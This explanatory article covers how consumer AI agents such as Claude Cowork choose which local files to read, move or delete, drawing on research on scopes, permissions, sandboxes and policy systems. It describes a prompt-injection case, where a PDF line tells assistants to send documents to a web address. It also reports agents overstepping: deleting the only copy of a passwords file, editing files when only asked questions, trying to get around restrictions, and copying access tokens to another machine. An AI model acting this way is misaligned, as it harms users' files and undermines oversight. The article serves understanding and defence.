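# Zero-configuration agent interfaces: how consumer AI products decide when to act on a user's local files

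## What an assistant has to decide before it opens a file

Consumer AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can read, edit, move and delete files on a person's own computer in response to an ordinary sentence. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the help page for Claude's file-handling feature, gives the example "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date." Claude can respond by sorting hundreds of files into new folders, even though the request names no individual file and specifies no settings. In a zero-configuration interface like this, the user states a task and the product chooses the mode, tools and files. The only setup is installing the app and answering any prompts that appear.

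### How a text model reaches the disk

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Instead, it makes a tool call, a structured message that names an operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and supplies details such as the file's location. The app has already given the model a list of the operations it may request. When a tool call arrives, the app performs the operation and sends the result back as text, and the model continues from there. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." These steps usually repeat until the model replies without a tool call. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through such repeated steps.

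For the Downloads request, the model might first request a list of the folder's contents, and the app would return names, sizes and dates. The model then requests a new folder for PDFs, then a move of eleven files into it, and so on, and ends with a written summary. Because every step goes through the app, the app can refuse it or hold it for the user's approval before it changes anything on the disk.

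The parts can be on different machines. As of late November 2026, Cowork tasks ran on Anthropic's servers, and Claude reached local files through the Claude Desktop app, which had to be open on the user's computer. If the user sent the Downloads request from a phone while that computer was off, Claude could not sort the folder.

### Four decisions behind every request

Before the first file opens, somebody or something has to choose between answering and acting. "How do I sort my downloads by date?" calls for an explanation and "Sort my downloads by date" for moved files, while "Can you sort my downloads by date?" could be either. Users of Claude used to settle this themselves by picking a mode, and Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* offered them help in telling which tasks belonged where. By early December 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the product page,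 had every conversation starting as a chat, with the file capabilities coming in when a task needs them. (Some accounts still had the two modes, since the change was reaching users gradually.)

The assistant also has to decide which files the user means. "My Downloads folder" refers to one place on most computers, but "my tax documents" might cover files in five places, some with names like scan0043.pdf.

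The agent has to decide whether a request requires only reading files or also changing them. A summary only requires reading, while sorting requires moving files. "Tidy up" is harder to interpret, because some people would expect it to include deleting duplicates and others would strongly object to that.

Last, the agent can ask the user before acting or proceed without asking. It asks with a permission prompt, a message that pauses the agent until the user allows or denies an action. As of late November 2026, Cowork showed one before permanently deleting any file.

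Developers of ordinary software can usually decide in advance what a program should access, because a program such as a photo editor does a known job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this approach breaks down for agents. A language model can do the work of almost any program, and no developer is there to write an access policy for each task. The only person present is the user, who describes the task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

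### Three sets of files

It helps to keep apart three sets of files that everyday talk about "access" runs together:

- The granted scope is the files the agent is technically able to reach.
- The inferred scope is the files the model takes the user's request to cover.
- The touched scope is the files the agent in fact reads, changes, moves or deletes.

*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes a trial from Cowork's launch day that shows all three scopes. Willison attached a single folder called blog-drafts and asked for the drafts he had started within the last three months, had not yet published and could finish soonest. The granted scope was that folder and everything in it. The model's first tool call searched it for text, Markdown and HTML files modified in the last 90 days and found 46. Those search criteria were the inferred scope, and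 they did not quite match the request. They would include a draft begun two years ago and corrected last week, but miss a recent draft in Word format. The touched scope came next, as the agent began reading the files it had found and ran 44 web searches to check which of them Willison had already published.

Willison called the answer good, although one of the three suggested drafts was an upgrade guide he had never intended for the blog. The loose filter did no harm because the agent only had to read and recommend drafts. If he had asked it to delete every draft he had started more than three months ago, substituting "modified" for "started" would have determined which files it deleted.

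The sets can also differ in ways that don't show in the result. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) classes a run as over-privileged if the agent crossed the boundaries of its task, even if the final answer is correct. A user who checks only whether the folder looks tidy would miss that. Using more privilege than a task needs seems common, at least in the choice of tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

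### The setup that remains

Most "zero-configuration" products still need the user's permission. On its product page in early December 2026, Anthropic still described the user as choosing the folders and tools. Connecting a folder to the assistant (a folder grant) sets or widens the scope of its access. Windows or macOS may also show its own permission prompt.

So the user still has to do the setup, but in pieces, as the task requires each one. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced computer use, the feature with which Claude operates the mouse and the screen, in March 2026 "with no setup required", yet according to the product page, Claude asks permission before it accesses each application. This arrangement has some merit, because a person can judge a request for a folder better during the task than on a settings page a week earlier. But that person is also in the middle of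 a job and wants the prompt gone.

### From upload to message box

The earliest way to show an assistant a file was to upload it. The user picked a document and the service received a copy, so the model could not change the original or access other files in the same folder.

Direct access to local files came first to people willing to edit a configuration file. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI apps to outside data and tools. To give Claude Desktop access to a folder, the user opened the developer settings and edited a file in JSON, a structured text format, to specify a small program for file operations and the folders it could reach. This was inconvenient, but users knew which folders they had shared because they had typed the paths themselves. According to the official Model Context Protocol guide, Claude would work on the files only with the user's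 explicit permission for each action. Packaged extensions later removed the manual editing, and Anthropic's *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* compared installing one to adding a browser extension.

Cowork, launched in January 2026, let users choose a folder in the app instead of specifying a path. Once the user grants access, Claude can read, edit or create files in that folder, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026). Willison saw little difference from Claude Code, Anthropic's existing agent for programmers, beyond a less intimidating interface and a protective boundary that users got without having to know the term for it. In September 2026, Anthropic began to remove the choice of mode as well, leaving a single message box.

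Over these steps, users came to select files less precisely. They first chose one document, then a folder, and in the message box they make much of the selection by writing a sentence.

### When picking the file was the permission

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed building permission into actions the user already takes. For example, pressing a camera button takes a picture and also permits the app to take that one picture. This was meant to replace two common ways of granting access. Some systems showed a list of permissions when the user installed an app, and agreeing once gave the app permanent access. Others interrupted with prompts, which mostly appeared when the user already meant to say yes and so taught people to ignore them.

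For files, the equivalent is the "Open" dialog. The app cannot browse the disk. A trusted part of the system shows the dialog, the user picks a document, and the app receives only that document. Choosing the file grants permission to use it, so no separate permission prompt is needed. Two experimental desktop systems, CapDesk and Polaris, used this approach earlier, and by 2012 Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 had adopted it for file picking.

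The method depends on the click having a fixed meaning. Roesner and colleagues contrasted it with earlier attempts to guess from past behaviour what access a user intended, and wrote that theirs "requires no such inference". Their design also allowed for speech, so saying "Take a picture" could give an app access to the camera. But a trusted component had registered that phrase with the operating system beforehand, and it could mean only one thing. "Look at my drafts from the last three months" has no registered meaning, so a model has to interpret it, which brings back the guesswork that the 2012 design had removed.

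When a user grants access to a folder, the old principle still applies to the folder itself, because the user picks it. It doesn't apply to the files inside, because the model selects them without a user action for each one. Roesner and colleagues found that access apart from the user's actions was harder to keep to least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the access its job requires. They could treat such access as an exception, because only five of the 100 popular Android apps they examined needed full permanent access. An agent sorting a folder normally opens files this way. Requiring a click for each of several hundred files would make the principle apply to them again, but it would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

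People may not notice the change either. In a survey of 139 people for the 2012 work, over 40% wrongly believed that apps could see the clipboard only when the user pasted. Similarly, a user who mentions three files in a message could easily assume that the assistant can't see the rest of the folder.

Later research tries to recover some of what the click provided. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which Roesner co-wrote, observes that a plain-language request often reveals what the user would allow. Because such requests can be ambiguous, it proposes acting on confident predictions and returning uncertain ones to the user. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which the user types a plain sentence giving the agent access to, say, only the July part of a calendar. A model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user reviews before it takes effect.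 This review restores a deliberate human act between the sentence and the access, but it gives the user one more thing to read. Five of the 21 permission systems surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) instead predict the policy from context, typically including the user's request, and never have the user specify one.

### Sandboxes, approval modes and hidden instructions

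A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits the files and network an agent's commands can reach. It works even if the model misreads the request. The boundary also covers other programs the agent starts, according to *Sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex. In June 2026, the default for local work let Codex edit files and run routine commands inside its workspace. But a sandbox cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted changes to the files it leaves open. Anthropic similarly says that Cowork's isolated environment does not limit what Claude can do with access the user has granted.

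An approval mode determines which actions wait for the user's permission, which are reviewed by a model before they run, and which run without either check. As of late November 2026, Cowork's modes were Manual, Auto and Skip, in descending order of how often the agent consults the user. Approving a request can also expand the agent's scope. Under one Codex policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it, so a user who approves in a hurry may give it wider access.

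Prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that it acts for someone other than the user. This works because the user's request and the contents of a file both reach the model as text, and agents, as Michael and Roesner put it, "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a folder, and a downloaded PDF in it contains a line telling AI assistants to send the other documents to a web address. If the agent opens the PDF to see what kind of document it is, it reads that line and may follow it. Opening a file is therefore riskier for an agent than for a person. A sandbox that blocks the network can stop the documents from leaving, and a permission prompt gives the user a chance to refuse. At Cowork's launch, Anthropic also advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. Willison thought this unfair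 to people who do not program, and someone who wanted a tidy Downloads folder has little reason to know what such an action would look like.

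## How one plain request becomes a set of files

Suppose a user types the help page's request, "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date," and the folder holds 340 loose files and three subfolders. By the end of the task, the agent will have decided which of them to move and where.

### The Downloads request, step by step

The model has to turn a folder's name into a path, the folder's exact location on the disk. It works this out from the user's words and the folders it can reach. As of late November 2026, Claude could read and write only in folders the user had connected, according to Anthropic. If the user has connected Documents but not Downloads, the model has to request access to Downloads even when the user clearly means that folder. A second Downloads folder, such as one on an external drive, would make the name ambiguous.

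Next, the agent lists the files. Before opening any, it has to decide what counts as "in" the folder. One of the three subfolders, Thesis backup, holds 90 files that the user arranged long ago. The request doesn't exclude them, but the folder's name and the matching names of its files suggest leaving it alone, as would most people's sense of what "organize" means.

Whether the agent must open files depends on what the user means by "type". If the user means PDF, picture or installer, the file extension is usually enough. If the user means invoice, ticket or manual, the agent needs descriptive file names. A name like scan0043.pdf is almost as unhelpful as a random one, so the agent has to look inside the file, where it may also find hidden instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a test in which agents answered the same questions from the same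 documents in different folder layouts. They needed 3 to 6 search steps on average when the files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and sat in deeply nested folders.

Then the model picks categories. "By type and date" could mean a folder for each type with months inside it, or the reverse. "Date" could mean the day the file was created, last changed or downloaded, and for a 2019 photo downloaded yesterday, those dates are years apart. Earlier turns in the conversation may help the model choose, for instance if the user has just complained about not finding last month's invoices. Stored preferences may also help. Cowork tasks start from what Claude remembers of the user's chats unless the user turns memory off, and a user can attach standing instructions to a folder. Claude can also update those instructions during a session, so a later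 tidy-up may rely partly on text the model wrote.

The plan is the inferred scope written out as a list of moves, each with an old path and a new one. Mistakes are easiest to catch at this stage. A careful agent checks for two files that would end up with the same name in the same folder, downloads still in progress, and files that have to stay together, such as a saved web page and its folder of images.

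The agent starts moving files only at this point. It may request the moves one at a time or run a short script that makes them all. If the script uses a wrong rule, it applies that rule to all 340 files before anyone sees a result. Moving a file doesn't change its contents, so the agent can put everything back if it has kept its list of old paths.

The final report also involves inference, because the model chooses what to mention. "I sorted your files into six folders" may be true even if the agent skipped three files that were open in another program. A careful agent lists the folder's contents again and compares them with the plan before it writes the summary.

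### Three shorter requests with more to guess

"Clean up my Downloads" again makes the place clear, but not the operation or whether it is permanent, since "clean up", like "tidy up", may or may not include deleting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with a similarly casual request on a folder containing two junk files, two ordinary project files, and .env.old, the only copy of the passwords for a live service. The acceptable result was to delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. The word "old" in the name suggested that the file could be deleted, but the agents could have found evidence against this by opening it. An agent should therefore look inside files first. It can then move any it is still unsure about into a folder called "To review", where the user can correct a wrong guess in a minute.

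"Find my tax documents" has the opposite difficulty. Finding files does little or no harm, but the request doesn't specify where to look or which files count. The files may be scattered over several folders, and "my" excludes a spouse's tax return saved next to the user's own. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with 581 questions about the contents of three personal computers, built from more than 2,000 real people's files. On questions that required piecing together a picture of the user, such as habits or plans, the best system got 48.3% right. One persistent problem was telling apart the people and things that the files concerned. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The agents could also search the whole disk. A consumer agent with one connected folder should search that folder, report what it found there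 and ask before going further, because a confident "here are your tax documents" would hide the fact that it hadn't searched the other folders.

The request "Fix that contract" leaves much unclear about both the file and the edit. "That" may refer to a file from earlier in the conversation, or to one the user had open a minute ago, which the agent may not be able to see. The blogger coherencearchitect, in *Anthropic Dropped a New Feature Today*, imagines a folder containing final_v3_really_final_THIS_ONE.xlsx, and an agent that treats the wrong file as authoritative and overwrites another. "Fix" could mean correcting typos, repairing the numbering or changing a clause the user dislikes. A careful agent first looks for files that could be the contract. If it finds two, it names them and asks the user which one to fix. If it finds one, it can correct the typos in a copy and list the changes.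 If it finds none, or if the only problem is a term the two parties have to negotiate, it should stop and tell the user why.

### Measuring the gap

Two fractions describe how far the agent's files differ from the right ones. Let N be the set of files the task needs and T the set the agent touches. Write T∖N for the files in T that are not in N, and bars for the number of files in a set. Then

overreach = |T∖N| / |T|

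shortfall = |N∖T| / |N|

People who build search engines will recognise these as one minus precision and one minus recall.

Say the user wants all 12 tax documents moved into one folder. The agent touches 60 files, including 10 of the 12. Overreach is 50/60, or 83%, and shortfall is 2/12, or 17%. The overreach figure may be misleadingly high, because the 60 may include files the agent opened but did not move. For example, it may have opened all 60 and moved only 11, 10 of them correctly.

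| What is counted | N | T | In both | Overreach | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened, against the 12 documents | 12 | 60 | 10 | 83% | 17% |
| Files opened, with unavoidable checks added to N | 42 | 60 | 40 | 33% | 5% |
| Files moved | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9% | 17% |

The middle row assumes that a careful person would also have had to open 30 of the wrong files, because nobody can rule out a file like scan0043.pdf without opening it. Which of the first two rows is fairer depends on what the user objects to. Someone with medical letters in the folder may care about every file opened, whatever the reason. The last row shows the damage, and the 9% there is a single file, perhaps the spouse's tax return, that is now in the wrong place.

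The main weakness of both fractions is that they count every file equally. In one run of the five-file cleanup, an agent deleted all five files. N was the two junk files and T was all five, so shortfall was zero and overreach was 60%. Overreach would have been just as high if the three extra files had been junk from another program. Someone also has to choose N beforehand, and for a request like "clean up" two reasonable people would write different lists. An agent that asks a question and touches nothing has a shortfall of 100% and no defined overreach, so the fractions shouldn't be applied to a run that is waiting for an answer.

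Qu and colleagues use a similar rule. They count an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as stored keys. Looking at a holiday photo without authorisation therefore doesn't count.

### Whether agents ask

Before an agent chooses which files to work on, it has to determine whether the user wants anything done at all. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue as the user. In one version of the test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited, created or deleted files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Before one of these edits, Kimi K3's reasoning included the line "This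 is a question, but it might be inviting a solution." A model scored the sessions, and a human who rechecked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three because the agent had changed only comments or notes, not working code. A programmer can ignore such edits, but an unrequested change to the wording of a contract or letter damages the document itself.

When the user does want action, a vague object such as "that contract" seems to do more harm than a vague verb such as "fix". In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 tasks involved in running live software, such as deleting an outdated copy of some code. They phrased each task in 32 ways, keeping the correct action the same, and tested agents with permission prompts switched off. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the user named the exact target, but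 only 8.6% of the time when the wording was as loose as "the old one". Making the intended action vague instead lowered the figure from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Agents asked more often as the target got vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target is easy to ask about, since the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Greater danger had no such effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to a shared system. The rate of asking ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% across the five combinations of model and product. One model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model a built-in way to ask the user a question. The models were small or are now old, so these rates have probably changed, but the gap between two programs running the same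 model is harder to explain by age.

An unstated limit is harder still for an agent to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 tasks in seven versions each. One version gave full instructions, and each of the others left the goal, the background information or the limits either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and carries out its tool calls), for 20,160 runs. Agents completed 77.0% of tasks with full instructions and 13.8% with the goal missing. With the limits missing, they completed 77.5%, but the share of runs that stayed within those limits fell from 98.7% to 4.7%.

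The second drop suggests that agents rarely guess an unwritten rule and rarely ask whether there is one. The 4.7% figure doesn't measure disobedience, because the scoring held agents to rules that nobody had told them, in an environment stocked with tools for breaking those rules. On average across the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised success by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear and about 3 where the limits were unclear. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which prompts it to ask, but an agent told to clean up a folder has no reason to stop and ask when the user forgets to add "but keep anything from work".

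The 98.7% is encouraging because agents nearly always kept to the limits they were given. A user can get much of the benefit by adding half a sentence stating the limit. Qu and colleagues found something similar when they removed explicit statements of what the agent was allowed to do from 76 paired scenarios. In Claude Code, overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6. For the first model, the effect shrank to 2.6 points in a larger set where the wording and files also varied, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

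Instructing a model to ask more questions doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Training works better. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. But those were written instructions, with no folder to search first. A good file agent should often find the answer on the disk instead of asking the user.

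Questions also burden the user. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew, and a trained model matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Some tests now account for this burden. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which takes points off for needless questions as well as missed ones.

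A more basic objection to relying on questions comes from coherencearchitect: "If it can decide when to ask, it can decide when not to." A model that mistakes a rewrite for routine cleanup won't ask about it. The objection holds for questions the model chooses to ask. It applies less to prompts the app requires regardless of the model's judgment, such as Cowork's before a permanent deletion, but those prompts cover only operations that somebody listed in advance.

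### How often agents do more than the user asked

There is no single rate at which agents overstep, and the two largest attempts to measure one disagree. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks, with permission checks off. On the three models they tried in every product, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing by default, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published later the same month by several of the same researchers, reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 trials, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% depending on the combination of model and product. In that test, OpenHands had the highest average rate, at 36%.

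The second test concentrated its trials on the scenarios where each agent most often went wrong, added small nudges to the wording and files, and counted any file that appeared or disappeared without a request. The paper describes the results as elicitation rates, which measure how often a determined tester can bring the behaviour out, not how often it occurs in everyday use. Neither test is a sound basis for choosing a product, but both show the same model behaving very differently in different harnesses. In the first test, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so a user can't infer much about a file assistant from its model's name.

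To measure something closer to ordinary use, Lim and Neo also had a model score their continued sessions for general overreach from 1 to 10. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score. So most sessions stayed within what the user asked, even though the testers had set up each one to tempt the agent.

Developers report such cases in the documents they publish with new models, and Lim and Neo collect three from 2026. Moonshot describes "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that in rare cases Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to reach some version of the user's goal. OpenAI reports that when a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job alive, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. Anthropic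 and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal traffic, which outsiders can't examine.

This evidence is limited, and almost all of it comes from programmers' tasks. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only one paper that measured unrequested actions. *MyPCBench* (2026) points out that most tests of agents that operate a whole computer run on empty desktops, without years of personal files. Those tests can't measure how often an agent would delete something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of someone's wedding photos. The rates above could be too high for a sorted Downloads folder or too low for a cluttered one.

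### Writing a policy before the work begins

Several research systems try to set the agent's limits before it starts. A model reads the request and writes a policy, which is a short list of permitted operations with conditions attached. An ordinary program then enforces the policy.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Conseca. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, some sample policies and whatever background the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, that background included the names of all files and folders but not their contents. For each operation, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a condition the operation's details must meet, and a reason in plain English. For a request to organise files, it might allow deletion only for paths that begin with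 /tmp/, because only temporary files should be deleted. For the Downloads request, a sensible policy would allow moves within Downloads and forbid all deletion.

Each time the agent proposes a command, a program that uses no model checks it against the policy and either allows it or refuses it and tells the agent why. A line hidden in a PDF may fool the agent, but neither the program nor the model that wrote the policy reads the PDF. The decision to trust file names is harder to justify for a Downloads folder, because websites and strangers chose many of the names.

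On 20 tasks with files and email, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed rule that forbade only deletion gave 12.2, and a fixed rule against all changes gave zero. Most of the drop came when the agent was refused a step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before filling it, and the rather basic agent couldn't find another way. Unlike the fixed rules, Conseca took the context of the user's request into account. It blocked the forwarding of emails when the user had only asked for them to be sorted, but allowed it when the user had asked the agent to act on urgent messages. The fixed rule against deletion allowed forwarding in both cases. The test was small and used a prototype that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a current agent might well find its way around more refusals.

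A policy fixed at the start works poorly for tasks whose steps become clear only along the way, like "do what my manager's email asks". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes a tight first version from the request and proposes an update after each step. A solver, a program that answers logic questions exactly, then checks whether the update would permit anything the old policy did not. An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while one that adds any waits for approval from a person or a preset rule.

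For the Downloads request, the first policy might allow only listing the folder. After seeing the list, the model proposes allowing moves into six new subfolders, which someone has to approve because it adds permissions. If a PDF then leads the model to propose allowing files to be sent to a web address, that addition also needs approval. On AgentDojo, a set of tests with hidden instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

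Those results concern attackers, not honest requests that are misread. The approach is weak against misreadings because the model that writes the policy has to interpret the same sentence as the agent does. If it takes "clean up my Downloads" as permission to delete old files, the policy will allow deletion, and the program will approve every deletion the agent proposes. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that a policy can be no better than its writer's understanding of what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and adds that hostile text in a tool's results could lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver catches that loosening if whoever approves additions is paying attention, but it can't catch a first policy that was too broad, because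 nothing is ever added.

A written policy does let a user catch a misreading before it does any harm. A user who wanted files sorted would object at once to the line "May delete any file in Downloads older than 90 days." Conseca lets developers show users the policy and the reasons for it, and ask for approval. But the reason and the rule can differ. In a sample policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian print, the stated reason limits replies to people on the user's work email list, while the rule accepts any address at the company. A user who read only the English explanation would have approved a broader rule than the one it described.

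## Claude: from a chosen folder to a single message box

Claude's users control its work through the folders they connect, a setting for how often Claude checks with them, and, until September 2026, a choice between chatting and handing over a task. These controls are coarser than a written policy that users could read before a task starts, which Claude doesn't give them. During 2026 Anthropic still let users choose which folders to connect, but it began to remove the choice between chat and task, moved most of the work onto its own servers, and started to change how often Claude checks with users by default.

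### January: a tab, a folder and a virtual machine

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Macs, available only to subscribers to its Max plan for individuals. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it four days later, and Windows users on 10 February. The user clicked "Cowork" in the app's sidebar, gave Claude a folder and described the task. Clicking the tab marked the request as a task rather than a question, and choosing the folder set the granted scope. "Claude can't read or edit anything you don't give it explicit access to," Anthropic wrote at launch. It also warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and might misinterpret instructions.

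Anthropic's release note described Cowork as running "in an isolated VM" (a virtual machine, or simulated computer) on the user's computer. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, as of October 2026, when a task runs on the user's computer, only shell commands and code that Claude writes run inside the VM. The tools that read and write files run directly on the computer, and the app checks that they stay within the connected folders. These tools keep working if the VM fails to start.

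The VM keeps a bad script away from the rest of the computer, while a permission check in the app keeps Claude's file tools out of folders the user hasn't connected. Neither protects the files inside a connected folder. In its documentation for companies that run Claude Desktop through another provider, Anthropic states that the agent can read and write every file in a connected folder that the user's own account can reach. It tells administrators to list specific working folders rather than the home folder, which contains SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers).

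A person at home has no administrator to pass on that advice, so the folder the app suggests matters. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the suggested location for a new project from Documents to a dedicated Claude folder, according to the desktop app's changelog. Someone who accepts the suggestion without thinking is now less likely to share years of old documents. The changelog also lists an 18 June fix to the approval card the app uses to ask for folder access. Before the fix, the card garbled some Windows file paths, so some users may have approved a folder whose name they couldn't read.

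### March: the mouse and the screen

Anthropic added computer use on 23 March. Like the release notes, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) said that no setup was needed, although the user had to enable the feature. By early November, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* said more accurately that there was "no setup required other than enablement". To enable the feature, the user has to find a switch in the settings and turn it on.

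Claude is supposed to try connectors first, which are links to outside services such as Gmail or Slack, and then a browser. It should control the screen only if neither works, because clicking through an app is slower and goes wrong more often.

The folder rule doesn't apply to computer use, which has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks about apps instead of folders. Anthropic blocks some apps by default, including trading and cryptocurrency apps, and users can block others.

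An app is a much looser boundary than a folder. Someone who approves a word processor has in effect approved any document it can open, including documents in folders they never connected. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an extra warning that appears before the user approves an app that gives access to the file system, the command line or system settings. One app can also open another. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

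As of October, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, whichever mode the user has chosen. But the same guide describes computer use as running "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", so the prompt might not appear if Claude emptied the Trash by clicking on it. The safeguard there is Claude's training, which teaches it to avoid modifying or deleting files through the screen, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may occasionally do so anyway.

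### July to September: the choice of mode goes

In spring 2026, Cowork still ran only in the desktop app and needed the computer to stay awake, while chat also worked on the web and on phones, according to Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*. On 7 July Anthropic began to bring Cowork to the web and to phones, and chat and Cowork came to share one message box with an option for each. Anthropic claimed in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that delegating was now "as easy as asking".

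On 16 September Anthropic announced that it would remove the two options as well. Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, quotes the company's reason: users of Cowork and of Claude Design, a separate tool for visual work, "told us the frustrating part was deciding where a task belonged". Work started in one place also didn't carry over to the other. Claude now decides whether a message needs a quick answer or a longer piece of work.

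An example from Anthropic, retold in TestingCatalog's *Claude merges Cowork and chat into one experience* (2026), illustrates the case for the change. A user asks how last week's sales pipeline looked, then asks for a report on it in their usual style, then for five slides for the leadership. Under the old arrangement, the user would have had to notice that the conversation had turned from a question into a task and start again in Cowork.

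The change reached Pro and Max subscribers first, over several weeks. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Cowork Merger* (2026), Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators at least 30 days' notice but gave Team and Free users no date. By late November the rollout also covered Ultra, another plan for individuals, and Team and Enterprise organisations that had turned it on. An account that has the new version can't return to the old one. Users have the new version if they no longer see "Chat" and "Cowork" in the message box.

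With the old Chat option, cautious users could keep Claude out of their folders whatever they typed, unless they had installed an extension for local files. The closest remaining option is an incognito chat, where Claude can't create files or run code in the new version, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. But incognito chats also leave no history and add nothing to Claude's memory, which is a lot to give up for someone who only wants an answer. The alternative is to connect no folders.

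### October: the work moves to Anthropic's servers

Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Pro and Max have run in the cloud, even when the user starts them on a desktop computer. Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" setting and moved anyone still using it to the cloud the next time they opened the app. "There's nothing to set up, and you can't switch back," according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks that users had already started on their computers stayed there.

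Suppose a user now asks Claude to add up the invoices in a connected folder. Claude works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, which can't access the user's home network. When it needs an invoice, it sends a request to the Claude Desktop app on the user's computer, over a connection that Anthropic manages. The request goes through only if the app is open, the folder is connected and the user's permissions allow that action. Claude then gets a copy of the file and processes it on Anthropic's servers. Each invoice needs a separate request. If the user closes the app partway through, the task keeps running but can't reach the remaining files.

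As of 20 November, a cloud session could reach local files only if the user had started it on the desktop or it was a scheduled task. A user could start the invoice job on the desktop and direct it from a phone, but a job started on the phone couldn't open the folder even if the computer was on.

Anthropic tells users, "Your folders stay on your computer." That is accurate, but the contents of any file Claude opens are sent to Anthropic. Text that Claude read during local tasks also went to Anthropic, because its model has never run on users' own machines. The rest of the work has now moved off users' computers too, including the copied files, the code that handles them and the saved session. Deleting a session also deletes the copies, and Anthropic says it clears deleted tasks from its storage within 30 days.

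The move to the cloud has a safety benefit because code that Claude writes no longer runs on the user's computer and can change local files only through the desktop app. A script that sorts 340 downloads, for example, would have to send its file moves through the app, where the permission checks apply. But very large files and large numbers of files may take longer, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

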